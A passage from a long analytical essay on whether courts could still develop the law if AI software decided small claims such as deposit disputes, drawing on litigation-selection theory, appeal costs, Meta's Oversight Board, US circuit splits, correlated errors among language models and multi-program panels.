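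Letting associations refer cases to a judge would probably find more outdated rules per hour of the judge's time than any random sample. An association can also bring several claims with different facts and pay for proper argument, which a single tenant will not do over a wall fitting. But associations choose questions that suit their members and their fundraising, and landlords' groups tend to have more money than tenants' groups. Finding a rule that is unfair to people whom no association represents would still require the random sample, or a tenant persistent enough to ask for a human.

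## Would the right cases reach human appeal courts?

A tenant who gets a person to read her claim may win back the cost of her charger, but that person's ruling helps the next tenant only if it binds the tribunal. Under the most common proposal for automated justice, human judges hear the appeals and their rulings bind the software. This needs no novelty flag and hardly any new institutions. But the judges would hear only the questions that litigants bring them, and people usually appeal to recover or keep money, regardless of whether their case would help develop the law.

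### Why the cases people fight are unusual

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), the American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why disputes that reach a judgment differ from the rest. Going to court costs both sides money, so they do better to settle if they roughly agree about who would win. They fight when their forecasts differ by more than a certain amount:

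*P*t − *P*l > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

*P*t is the tenant's estimate of her chance of winning, and *P*l is the landlord's estimate of that same chance. *J* is the sum at stake, *C* is what going to court would cost the two of them together, and *S* is what settling would cost them. Suppose they are arguing over £1,000, court would cost £400 and settling would cost £100. The right-hand side is then 0.3. If the tenant puts her chances at 80 percent and the landlord puts them at 40, the gap is 0.4 and they go to court. If both put her chances at around 90 percent, the landlord pays up.

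Forecasts differ most when a case is close, so close cases make up a much larger share of court cases than of all disputes. Suppose that in 1,000 disputed deductions, the landlord is plainly right in 900, the tenant is plainly right in 60, and 40 could go either way. If the plain cases settle and the close ones go to court and split evenly, each side wins 20. Anyone who judged landlords by that court's records would think they were wrong half the time, when they were right in 920 of the 1,000 cases.

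This is partly good news for legal change. If nobody knows whether a car charger counts as damage, two sensible people can give the tenant very different odds, so open legal questions should be more common among appeals than among claims in general. But blurred photographs also make a case close, without raising any question of law. The lawn deductions would hardly ever reach an appeal court. Both sides know the rule and put the tenant's chances near zero, so they have nothing to fight about until people begin to suspect that a judge might change the rule.

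Priest and Klein assumed that each side forecasts honestly but imprecisely and has the same amount at stake, and concluded that as forecasts become more accurate, plaintiffs should win close to half of the cases that reach judgment. Theodore Eisenberg's *Testing the Selection Effect* (1990) found that win rates in American federal courts varied too much between types of case for that figure to describe civil litigation as a whole. Steven Shavell later showed that if one side knows more than the other, almost any win rate is possible. Lee and Klerman proved in 2016 that the 50 percent result follows from Priest and Klein's assumptions, so the dispute is about how often those assumptions hold. The broader claim, that fought cases are not a fair sample of disputes, has much stronger support than the 50 percent figure.

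Appeals show a similar imbalance. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, followed 8,038 trials in 46 large American counties. Appeal courts reversed 41.5 percent of the trial results that defendants appealed but only 21.5 percent of those that plaintiffs appealed. Appeal judges may lean towards defendants, or defendants may pick their appeals more carefully. Either way, reversal rates alone don't measure how often trial courts made mistakes.

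### When an appeal costs more than the claim

Priest and Klein's formula implies that some small claims are never worth appealing for financial reasons. Suppose the charger deduction is £300, an appeal would cost the two sides £400 and settling would cost them £50. The right-hand side is then about 1.17. The two sides' forecasts of the tenant's chance of winning can't differ by more than 1, so they would have no financial reason to fight even if each were certain of winning. Some people would still appeal on principle, but the state of the law would have little effect on which cases were appealed.

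Real costs are often worse than that. According to Arbel, American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, and a common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370. Those figures are for ordinary disputes, not specifically appeals. At that rate, an average English deposit, worth very roughly $1,500, would buy about five hours of a lawyer's time. In England and Wales, the court fee for appealing a small claim is a little over £100, and the appellant normally needs a judge's permission. Someone who hires a lawyer usually can't recover the cost even if she wins, because the small-claims limits on recovering legal costs also apply to the appeal.

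A tenant representing herself might persuade a circuit judge in the county court, but the ruling would not bind other courts. To get a binding ruling, she would have to go on to the Court of Appeal, which accepts second appeals only if they raise an important point of principle or practice, or if there is some other compelling reason to hear them.

Good figures on appeals in the smallest claims are scarce, and appeal rates vary widely with the kind of case. Eisenberg's *Appeal Rates and Outcomes in Tried and Nontried Cases* (2004) covered American federal civil cases that ended between 1988 and 2000. Parties appealed in 10.9 percent of all filed cases and in about 40 percent of those that went to trial. These federal cases usually involve much more money than a deposit. In the county trials that Eisenberg and Heise studied, 549 of 8,038, or 7 percent, led to an appeal that ran to its conclusion.

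Germany's local courts are a closer match, since they handle most modest civil claims and all disputes over home tenancies. In recent years there has been roughly one appeal for every twenty cases they finished. Many of those cases ended without a judgment anyone could appeal, so the rate among contested judgments is higher.

The rules about who may appeal also matter. In California, a defendant who loses a small claim can appeal, but a plaintiff who loses cannot. A tenant who sues for her deposit is the plaintiff, so only her landlord could take the charger question to a higher court.

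German law does better for small cases that raise new questions. Below a certain value, which was €600 for more than twenty years, a party needs the first court's permission to appeal. The court must grant it, however small the sum, if the case is of fundamental importance, or if a higher court's ruling is needed to develop the law or keep courts consistent. But this relies on the first-instance judge to recognise such a case. Software replacing that judge would have to recognise open questions, which the novelty flags did poorly.

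In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Shavell gave a reason for not making appeals too cheap, which is that losing parties often know better than the court whether a decision was wrong. If an appeal costs something, people with good grounds will pay and others will not, so the system can correct its mistakes without checking every decision again. Suppose an appeal court reverses 80 percent of wrong decisions and 10 percent of right ones. A tenant appealing a £300 deduction would recover £240 on average if the decision was wrong and £30 if it was right. If an appeal costs more than £30 but less than £240, only tenants whose decisions were wrong can expect to gain by appealing.

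An automated tribunal could use Shavell's filter to find its software's errors at very little expense. But the lawn decision is correct under the current rule. If the tenant has a 2 percent chance of persuading a court to change the rule, an appeal over a £90 deduction is worth £1.80 to her, and a well-chosen fee will deter her from appealing, as the filter is meant to do. Her appeal might be worth far more to thousands of later tenants, but none of them will pay her fee.

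### Parties who play for the rule

The landlord's side often does include somebody who cares about later cases. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974) divided litigants into one-shotters, who go to court rarely, and repeat players, who have many similar cases over time. A one-shotter wants the best result in the current case, while a repeat player can afford to lose money on one case if that improves the rule for the rest. It therefore settles cases where it expects a bad ruling and fights those likely to produce a good one. Over the years, the decided cases come to favour repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

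Suppose a letting agent makes ten £300 deductions a year for chargers that tenants have fitted, worth £30,000 over a decade. One tenant appeals with a strong case: she had written consent, the charger is neat and the next tenant wants to use it. The agent refunds her £300 and she sensibly drops the appeal, because she has received everything she asked for. Another tenant fitted his charger badly, without asking, and cracked the wall. The agent fights his appeal, so the human judge considers the question only on the facts that suit the agent. The court rules for the landlord, and if it words the ruling broadly, software may apply it to every charger in the country.

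Galanter called his paper speculation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Wheeler and colleagues (1987) found that stronger parties did better than weaker ones in American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970, but only by about five percentage points. However, the study covered only cases that courts decided, so it could not count those that a repeat player had paid to keep out of court.

Automation would probably make this strategy easier. An agent with hundreds of machine decisions on file can see which sets of facts tend to win, and can use the same AI tools to estimate which appeals look dangerous. Human judges at first instance are less predictable, and some write down their doubts about a rule, which alerts others that the point is arguable.

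### Ten open claims a year

Suppose the parties appeal 2 percent of the invented tribunal's decisions, regardless of subject, to a human court whose rulings bind the tribunal. The appeal rate, like all the numbers here, is invented only to show how the design behaves. The court receives 2,000 appeals a year, ten of them from the 500 open claims. If landlords settle half of those, the court hears five of the ten.

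The table also shows the chance that at least one of the year's 40 charger claims gets through. The third row applies if Priest and Klein are right and people appeal open claims at five times the basic rate.

| Assumption | Open claims the court hears in a year | Chance of hearing a charger claim that year |
|---|---|---|
| Parties appeal 2% of all decisions | 10 | 55% |
| Landlords settle half of the open appeals | 5 | 33% |
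| Parties appeal 10% of open claims | 50 | over 98% |
| Parties appeal 2%, but landlords settle every charger appeal | about 9 | 0% |

The total number of open claims the court hears is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question. In the last row the court hears almost as many open claims as in the first, but none about chargers. Time helps only if nobody is settling claims selectively. If each charger claim has a steady 2 percent chance of reaching the court, the chance that at least one does so within five years is also about 98 percent, while a question that comes up only once has a 2 percent chance of being heard.

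The court also has to find the open claims among its appeals. At half a day each, 2,000 appeals would take five judges a full year, or about 100 judge-days for each open claim. Most of that time would be useful, since the judges would be correcting mistakes about leases and invoices. But a judge who has read 199 routine appeals may not be looking for a new question in the next one.

### When software writes the appeals

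AI tools reduce the cost of going to court, so some small appeals that were not worthwhile before should become so. If the appeal rate in the invented tribunal rose from 2 to 10 percent for all types of claim, 50 open claims would reach the court each year, almost certainly including a charger claim. But the court would receive 10,000 appeals and need 25 judges.

Briggs expects a wave of AI-drafted claims, and many appeals could follow, because a losing party who used a chatbot to write the claim only has to paste in the decision and ask for grounds of appeal. Briggs thinks any spare money for courts will probably go first to the backlog of criminal cases.

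Overloaded courts may respond in ways that hurt small appeals most. Arbel expects judges under pressure to demand stronger evidence, raise the standard of proof or widen the category of disputes too trivial to consider. A £500 minimum for appeals would immediately remove most deposit cases from the list, including those that raise the charger question. He adds that the costs that now keep good claims out of court also keep out abusive ones, so he doesn't think anyone can confidently predict the overall effect of removing those costs.

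Briggs rejects the obvious remedy, a higher court fee, and refers to the UK Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in a case brought by the trade union UNISON. The government had introduced fees for employment tribunals in 2013, and claims fell by roughly two-thirds. Ministers defended the fees partly by arguing that the people who use tribunals should pay for them. Lord Reed answered that other people benefit too, because lawyers use past cases to advise everyone else. He noted that the government's own written argument cited more than 60 cases, each named after someone who had gone to court. Shavell's losing tenant leaves this benefit to others out of her calculation.

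Software could help the judges sort the appeals. It would have better material than a flag at first instance, because each appeal comes with the machine's reasons and the loser's objections to them. In the Swiss test, models recognised leading decisions much better from a court's reasoning than from the facts alone. But parties could word their appeals to suit the sorting software, as they could with the flag.

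### Bringing better cases to the court

Fee waivers are the simplest way to help tenants, but they remove only the £100 or so that the court charges. The tenant still has to prepare her case and pay for a lawyer if she wants one. More public money for lawyers has not solved this problem in the United States. Arbel reports that legal-aid funding there rose from $1 billion to $1.76 billion between 2013 and 2022, after adjusting for inflation, but that 1.8 million people are still turned away each year because resources are limited. Waiving the fee for everyone would also remove Shavell's filter. A narrower rule might work better, under which the court refunds the fee whenever a judge agrees that an appeal raised an open question, even if the tenant loses.

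Organisations can take a small case much further than its value justifies. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled on an £85 parking charge. The Consumers' Association joined the case to argue against the charge, and the court used it, together with a commercial dispute worth millions, to restate the law on penalties in contracts. The driver lost. The case shows that a tiny claim can reach the highest court. It also fits Galanter's account of which ones do, because the parking company was a repeat player with good reason to want a ruling on its standard charge.

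Some legal systems let an official appeal when neither party will. In France, the chief prosecutor at the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, can challenge a civil judgment that breaks the law if the parties have let the time for appeal run out. This challenge is made "in the interest of the law", so the ruling doesn't change the result for the original parties. An official with this power over the deposit tribunal could ask the court to rule on chargers even after the agent had paid off every tenant who complained. But the French power covers only judgments that are contrary to law, so it would not reach the lawn decisions, which are lawful, unless Parliament worded it more widely.

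Judges can also have the power to move cases up to a higher court. In England and Wales, they can send an appeal that raises an important point directly to the Court of Appeal, which would save the charger tenant one of her two appeals. A German law that took effect in October 2024 deals with strategic settlement more directly. It lets the Federal Court of Justice pick a pending case as a leading case and answer the legal question even if the parties settle or withdraw. The court immediately used this power for a claim over leaked Facebook data. In November 2024 it ruled that losing control of personal data can by itself count as harm, and it suggested compensation of around €100. The claim did not settle, but settling would have gained the company little because the court could still have answered the legal question.

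The German rule helps only once a case has reached the top court, and a careful letting agent would settle long before that. To stop such settlements from preventing a ruling, the deposit court would need the power to take up any tribunal decision on its own initiative and to decide the legal question even after the tenant had her refund. It would also have to pay somebody to argue for the side that had dropped out, because a judge who hears only from the landlords' association about chargers learns little more than one who hears from nobody.

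### Meta's Oversight Board

A body much like this already reviews decisions from a largely automated system. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes posts and closes accounts on a scale that only software can manage, and it set up the Oversight Board to review some of those decisions. The Board's members include academics, lawyers and former politicians. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has committed to obey the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but need not accept them.

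The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and 65 decisions. That is one decision for roughly every 8,600 appeals, while the US Supreme Court takes at least one case in 70. Social Media Today reported that the Board received almost 400,000 appeals the previous year and made 53 decisions. These figures include only appeals that reached the Board. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate-speech rules.

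The appeals are not a representative sample of Meta's users. In 2024, a third came from the United States and Canada and a quarter from Europe. Only 7 percent came from Central and South Asia, although India has more Facebook users than any other country. The Board can correct for this because it chooses its own cases, and it looks for ones with wider relevance. Paolo Carozza, one of its co-chairs, told Platformer that the Board is especially valuable in the global South. Meta can also refer cases, but it referred only eight of the 558,235 cases.

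Settlement happens here too. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta admits its mistake after the Board has picked the case. The Board still publishes a decision, so Meta can't keep the case out of public view by conceding. The user won in these cases, which were nearly half of the total, but summary decisions involve no public comments and set no precedent for the Board.

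The Board has still changed Meta's rules, mostly through its recommendations. Meta used to remove posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", about anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it assumed the word was always praise. The word led to more removals than any other. The Board found that it has many meanings and asked for a narrower rule. After Meta adopted most of the Board's proposals, the daily number of posts containing the word that got more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent.

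The "shaheed" removals are the nearest real equivalent to the lawn deductions. Meta's systems were applying a clear rule, and the problem was the whole class of results. The rule reached the Board because Meta asked for advice on it through a procedure for general policy questions, not because someone appealed, so the change depended on the company already having doubts.

The Board's five-year report says Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74 percent, but it includes recommendations that Meta was still working on and others that it said it already followed. Published information showed that Meta had fully carried out 60 of the 317 recommendations made up to August 2025 and partly carried out another 47, about a third in total. That is still a respectable record for advice that Meta is free to ignore.

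Individual rulings seem to matter less. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Carozza called it "a little bit of a fiction" that they are very meaningful in themselves. He thinks a case helps only if the Board ties it to a wider problem. He also thinks that behaving like a court held the Board back, since courts wait for cases and rule narrowly. Platformer adds that a decision can take most of a year. Meta also changes its rules without the Board, as in January 2025, when its announcement of a looser hate speech policy surprised the Board.

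Until recently the Board did not review Meta's most severe penalty, closing an account. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the Board's first such review as a step towards transparency. The Board's 2026 ruling, listed in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. In October, Meta's automated systems took down the account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, apparently because it was unusually active, and the company apologised. The Board publicly criticised "recurrent enforcement failures" around the elections in the United States and Brazil without waiting for an appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). In December it took another case on a disabled account, which had Romanian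 fascist leaders in its profile picture, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

Other bodies are now handling the individual complaints that the Board cannot. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under EU law, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, and eligible cases rose ninefold between the first month and the last. RTÉ reported that platforms pay a fee for each case and that users paid nothing, so an appeal no longer costs users more than it is worth to them. Where the centre could review the post, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. People choose which decisions to dispute, so that figure is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong overall. The centre rules on one post at a time and cannot rewrite a platform's policy.

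The Board's future depends on the company it oversees. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and might end it after 2028. A month later Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The money goes into a trust, and Meta cannot take it back. This protects the Board's independence in the cases it hears now but does not guarantee that the Board will still hear cases in 2029. A court above the deposit tribunal would have firmer legal protection, but the ministry that automated the tribunal to save money would probably set the court's budget.

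## What do higher courts lose when lower courts no longer disagree?

A high court that can hear only a small share of its appeals needs a way to tell which ones raise a legal question worth its time. In the United States, the most useful sign is that lower courts have answered the same question differently. When the disagreement is between federal courts of appeals, lawyers call it a circuit split. About 70 percent of the US Supreme Court's cases involve questions that have divided lower courts, according to a 2008 article cited in *Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021). A program that gave every claimant in the country the same answer would remove this sign.

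### Seven years of phone searches

American police may search people they arrest, and whatever those people are carrying, without a warrant. The Supreme Court settled this in 1973, in a case about heroin in a crumpled cigarette packet. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, treated an arrested man's phone as another container and ruled that police could read the messages on it.

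In 2009 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that police generally needed a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. California's highest court sided with the police in 2011. The US Supreme Court declined to review either decision. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, let police look up a phone's own number without a warrant. Its opinion also discussed whether an accomplice could wipe a seized phone remotely, and whether police could prevent this by putting the phone in a bag that blocks signals. In May 2013 the First Circuit, in Boston, ruled that police needed a warrant even to read a call log. The Supreme Court took that case together with one from California, and in June 2014, in *Riley v. California*, all nine justices held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone.

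Most of the appeal courts that had ruled by then had sided with the police. They reasoned from the same 1973 precedent, and a phone in a pocket does resemble a cigarette packet in a pocket. A program trained on the earlier cases might have made that comparison in every state, just as the invented deposit tribunal might treat a car charger like a television bracket. The justices would then have had no opposing ruling to compare it with.

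The seven years also did harm. Many people whose phones police had searched before June 2014 gained nothing from the ruling, because courts still admitted evidence that officers had gathered in reliance on the decisions in force at the time.

### When should a high court stop waiting?

Many American judges and scholars think percolation is worth the delay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in 1995 that it may produce a "better informed and more enduring final pronouncement" from the Supreme Court. In 1985, Justice John Paul Stevens complained that his colleagues had ruled too soon on police searches of motor homes. He drew on a 1984 article by the law professors Samuel Estreicher and John Sexton, who argued that several lower-court rulings give the justices a range of wordings to choose from when they write a rule. They also thought the Court could watch how rival rules worked in different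 circuits, in areas such as trial procedure.

Coenen and Davis list other things the justices might learn. Different cases bring different facts, as when the defendant in the First Circuit case had a simple flip phone and the defendant in the California case had a smartphone. The justices might also learn how the public reacts to a lower court's ruling and how many courts have ruled each way.

*The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, by the political scientists Clark and Kastellec, presents a mathematical model of when the Supreme Court should stop waiting and settle a legal question. Lower courts choose one after another between two rules, A and B, and after each ruling the Supreme Court can settle the question or leave it open. Each round of delay does some harm, and does more if the lower courts are in conflict. Choosing the wrong rule does greater harm. The wrong rule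 is the one the justices would reject if they were certain what each rule would do, so the model can be used even where the law has no answer yet.

Each ruling for A changes the justices' belief that A is the better rule. If lower courts are equally likely to err in either direction, the formula is:

new belief = *v*(1 − *e*) / [*v*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *v*)*e*]

Here *v* is the belief before the ruling and *e* is the chance that a lower court chooses wrongly. Suppose the justices start at 50 percent and lower courts are wrong 40 percent of the time. One ruling for A raises their belief to 60 percent, a second to 69 percent and a third to 77 percent, while a ruling for B reverses one of these steps. If lower courts were wrong half the time, their rulings would not change the belief and waiting would be pointless. Waiting also has little value when lower courts are almost always right, because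 one ruling is enough.

Suppose the justices have seen one ruling. If they adopt it immediately, they have a 60 percent chance of being right. If they wait for two more and follow the majority, the chance is 65 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the uncertainty in the meantime does less harm than an extra one-in-twenty risk of a mistake that binds the whole country.

The model predicts that the justices will wait after an early split, because they are still unsure, and act after a late one, because they have already learned most of what they can. Clark and Kastellec tested this on 336 disputes that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995. When the lower courts first split at the second ruling, the Court took the question at once in 46 percent of the disputes. When they first split at the seventh, it did so in 71 percent. On average, 4.5 lower courts had ruled before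 the Court stepped in. The figures leave out splits that the Court never resolved, so they don't measure how often it waited and then never settled the question.

### The case against waiting

Until the 1950s, the standard guides to Supreme Court practice said that the Court would take a case as a matter of course when two appeal courts clearly conflicted. The Court's tolerance of such conflicts is newer and has always had critics. William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, wrote in 1986 that percolation, or leaving a question to develop in the lower courts, might make sense for "laboratory cultures or seedlings". He thought someone who had lost years earlier would take little comfort in learning that the case had helped the Court reach the right answer. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in 1983 to waiting to decide a question about how prosecutors picked juries, because prisoners could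 be executed before the Court got to it.

A split also means the law treats people differently based on where they are. After a 2005 ruling made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, similar defendants faced different standards on appeal depending on where they had committed their crimes. If courts in Leeds and Bristol disagreed about car chargers, a tenant in one city could lose £300 that a tenant in the other would keep, and a landlord with flats in both would need two versions of the lease.

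Coenen and Davis argue that the Supreme Court can usually get the same information without waiting. Outsiders file briefs in 98 percent of its cases, about 800 briefs a year, and scholars and bloggers provide more information. This fits the phone cases, where criminal-law professors told the justices about the signal-blocking bags in a brief, so the Court did not need the Seventh Circuit to point them out. Evidence from rival rules is also hard to interpret. In a 2012 case about eyewitnesses, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a stricter rule had caused "no flood of claims" in the four circuits that used it, but her only support was the four opinions that had adopted it. Trying out rival criminal procedures also means experimenting on defendants who never agreed to take part.

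They make an exception for questions on which judges have special experience, such as how a rule of procedure will work in a courtroom. They also acknowledge that much of their argument is informed speculation, since nobody has measured the benefits or the drawbacks.

However, they are asking whether the Supreme Court should delay answering a question it already intends to answer. They accept that a split among lower courts is a good reason to take up a question, and automation would remove that reason too. In 1900, when federal appeal courts often deferred to one another to keep the law uniform, the Seventh Circuit called the practice "pernicious" because the Supreme Court was more likely to act when the lower courts disagreed.

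The substitutes that Coenen and Davis rely on would also be scarce in the deposit tribunal. Companies and campaign groups write briefs for the US Supreme Court because its rulings affect the whole country. Few would write one in a dispute over a wall-mounted charger, at least until the question reached a court whose ruling bound everybody else.

### Eleven courts or eleven copies

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority of people who are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose eleven courts each have a 60 percent chance of choosing the better rule. The chance that at least six of them do is:

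sum for *k* = 6 to 11 of C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*) ≈ 0.75

If eleven courts decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. Eleven copies of one program that is right 60 percent of the time are all right or all wrong, so their majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

The difference is greater when all the courts agree. If the high court starts with no view and all eleven independent courts choose A, it can be 99 percent sure that A is better. Eleven copies of one program always agree, so their agreement leaves it 60 percent sure, however many thousands of claims the program has decided. In Clark and Kastellec's terms, waiting for another ruling from the same program has a drawback and no benefit.

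The calculation assumes that the courts err independently, so that one court's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real courts are not fully independent, because they read one another's opinions. If the first three courts decide independently and the other eight follow the majority of those three, the overall majority is right only 65 percent of the time, the same as with three courts. Coenen and Davis cite scholars who doubt that lower courts judge independently, and point to the long period in which courts followed each other on purpose. Clark and Kastellec assume independence in their model but note that judges in one circuit are sometimes persuaded by another. Judges also share a legal education and the same Supreme Court precedents, which is probably why so many of them compared phones to cigarette packets.

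Still, a judge who reads an earlier opinion can reject it, as the First Circuit did with the Fifth's. A second copy of a program cannot do that unless somebody gives it different instructions or training.

A program that was right 80 percent of the time would be right more often than the eleven courts' majority, and most claimants would be better off with it. But the high court would have no sign of which rules the program had gotten wrong. When the eleven courts split six to five, the split shows that the answer is doubtful.

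### Do different programs make the same mistakes?

Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers who each choose between a shared ranking of applicants and their own less accurate judgment. They showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use the shared ranking, even though each does better by adopting it. The result concerns hiring, but courts could end up in the same position if each sensibly bought the best program available.

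Buying different programs would help only if they made different mistakes. There is little evidence on this from legal tasks. In the test of missing authorities described earlier, Demir accepted a citation from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if another model chose the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of passages, so the other model had repeated about half of Gemini's mistakes exactly. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers closely resembled the right one and might have misled a human too.

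In the car-accident experiment described earlier, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from rival companies, never disagreed, while the judges often did. The case had an established answer, so the programs' agreement was a strength, and the judges' disagreement would have wrongly suggested that the question was open. The worry is that two such programs might agree just as completely on a question with no established answer.

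*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger study outside law by Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and suggests that the best ones are the most alike. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match 33 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies. These were mostly questions with known answers. Nobody appears to have measured how alike models are on questions that the law leaves open, perhaps because those questions have no answer key.

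### Patent law without splits

American patent law already works largely without circuit splits. In 1982 Congress created the Federal Circuit and gave it nearly all patent appeals, partly because the regional courts treated patents so differently that litigants fought over where to sue. This gave patent owners and their competitors one set of rules nationwide.

In 1990 the Federal Circuit ruled that a change in the law let patent owners sue a company almost anywhere its products were sold. Many chose the Eastern District of Texas, a largely rural area whose courts they thought favourable, and by 2015 it was receiving more than 40 percent of the country's new patent suits. No other appeal court could disagree with the Federal Circuit's interpretation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in 2017, 27 years after the ruling.

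Other corrections came faster. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Federal Circuit's near-automatic bans on infringing products in 2006 and its rigid test for whether an invention is obvious in 2007. In both cases, complaints from lawyers, economists and the companies paying for the litigation were enough to alert the justices to the problem without disagreement from rival circuits.

Coenen and Davis report that some scholars think patent law has become rigid and too easily influenced by interest groups. Suggested remedies include a more active Supreme Court and letting other circuits hear some patent appeals. They also point out that the Federal Circuit is specialised, unlike other courts, so it is hard to know how far its lack of rivals is to blame. The phone question took seven years and the Texas question took 27, but two examples can't show that splits speed up the law in general.

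The deposit tribunal would be in a worse position than the Federal Circuit, which has about a dozen active judges who sit in panels of three and publish their dissents, so the parties can at least see when its judges disagree. Patent litigants can also spend millions arguing that a rule is wrong. A single program would have no dissenting judges, and most of its litigants would have no reason to spend more than the deposit was worth.

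### Putting disagreement back

One remedy is to use several programs. For factual questions, Volokh proposes a panel of programs from competing vendors that would decide only by a unanimous or supermajority vote. Engineers call this dissimilar redundancy, and use separately written programs so that a fault in one does not bring down the whole system. Volokh thinks governments may need to preserve rival designs through grants or competition law. He also doubts the point of appealing from one program to "much the same program", though he allows that one design might be best at applying the law and another at developing it.

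Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent faults would explain. The students had apparently found the same parts of the problem hard. Language models trained on many of the same judgments have more in common than those students did, so they may also make the same mistakes.

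A panel could still help with legal change if the tribunal used its split votes as information. If two programs call the charger damage and one doesn't, a majority vote decides the tenant's claim but hides the disagreement. The tribunal could instead publish the split and send one claim of each kind to a judge. Or it could use one program for the north of England and another for the south. Judges could then study the consequences of real splits, but a tenant in Leeds would lose her £300 because of a purchasing decision, which few people would accept as a reason for the law to differ.

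Keeping some claims with human judges from the start would probably produce more varied answers. Unlike someone reviewing a random sample of machine decisions, the judges would decide without seeing the program's answer. Suppose the tribunal sends a random 10 percent of its claims to judges. They would decide 10,000 a year, including about four of the 40 charger claims. If four different judges heard those claims, and each had a 60 percent chance of ruling for the tenant, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least two disagreed. At an hour a claim, the work would take six people, and it would also keep the judges in practice.

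Somebody would have to compare the rulings, since four judgments about chargers are easy to miss among 10,000. Assigning cases by lot could also seem unfair, because one neighbour would get a human judge and another a program. Reserving whole districts for human judges would be easier to explain and would let local advisers learn which arguments work. But the districts would differ in other ways, such as how many tenants own electric cars, which would make differences between human and machine results harder to interpret. Large landlords might also learn to prefer one kind of district.

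Simulated disagreement would be cheapest. The tribunal could ask one program to write opinions in the style of eleven different judges, or to argue each side as strongly as it can. Like percolation, this would produce ideas and rival wordings for a rule. If Coenen and Davis are right that good briefs can replace lower-court opinions for that purpose, a program's briefs might too, including briefs for tenants who could never afford a lawyer. But nobody would live under the simulated rulings, so the tribunal could not learn from them how landlords and tenants respond to a rule. Counting the rulings on each side would also be misleading. Posner and Saran found that asking GPT-4o to act more like a judge barely changed its decisions, so eleven simulated judges would probably vote much as the program would by itself.

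Coenen and Davis also suggest that the Supreme Court, instead of waiting for more litigation, could take a case and ask the lower courts for their views while it is pending. This proposal seems better suited to the deposit tribunal than to the Supreme Court. A court that had accepted the charger appeal could send the papers to eleven county court judges and have each answer separately, before reading the others' answers or the program's. That would come closer than real appeal courts do to the independence behind the 75 percent figure, and it might take weeks instead of seven years. But all eleven would be looking at the same flat and the same lease, so the court would still have to find out about shared car parks some other way.

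## What happened when legislatures kept interpretation to themselves?

A court unsure how the law on deposits applies to car chargers could ask eleven county court judges, or it could ask Parliament, which made that law. In revolutionary France, judges who doubted what a statute meant sent the question to the legislature, under a procedure called the *référé législatif* (legislative referral) that began in 1790. Fourteen years later, under Napoleon's Civil Code, a judge who refused to decide a case because the law was unclear could face prosecution. Prussia tried a similar procedure in the 1790s and gave it up even sooner. Nobody has run a tribunal whose software refers unclear legal questions to a parliament, so these two experiments are the closest thing to a test.

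### Why the revolutionaries distrusted judges

In 1789 France had thirteen appeal courts called *parlements*, with about 1,100 judges between them. The judges had bought or inherited their posts, so the king could not easily replace them. A royal edict took effect in a parlement's region only after the judges had registered it, and during the eighteenth century they often held up edicts they disliked. They also issued general rulings, called *arrêts de règlement*, that bound everyone in the region much as a statute would.

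*L'interprétation du droit sous l'Ancien Régime* (Ledé, 2020) describes how French kings tried from the fifteenth century to limit or forbid interpretation by judges. The judges had a practical argument for interpreting the law. Northern France followed local custom and the south followed Roman law, while royal statutes and church law applied in both, and someone had to reconcile them. The judges also claimed to stand in for the king himself. From 1364 they wore red robes instead of mourning dress when they carried the dead king's body, to show that their authority had not died with him. Still, in 1667 Louis XIV forbade judges to interpret his ordinances and ordered them to bring their doubts to him.

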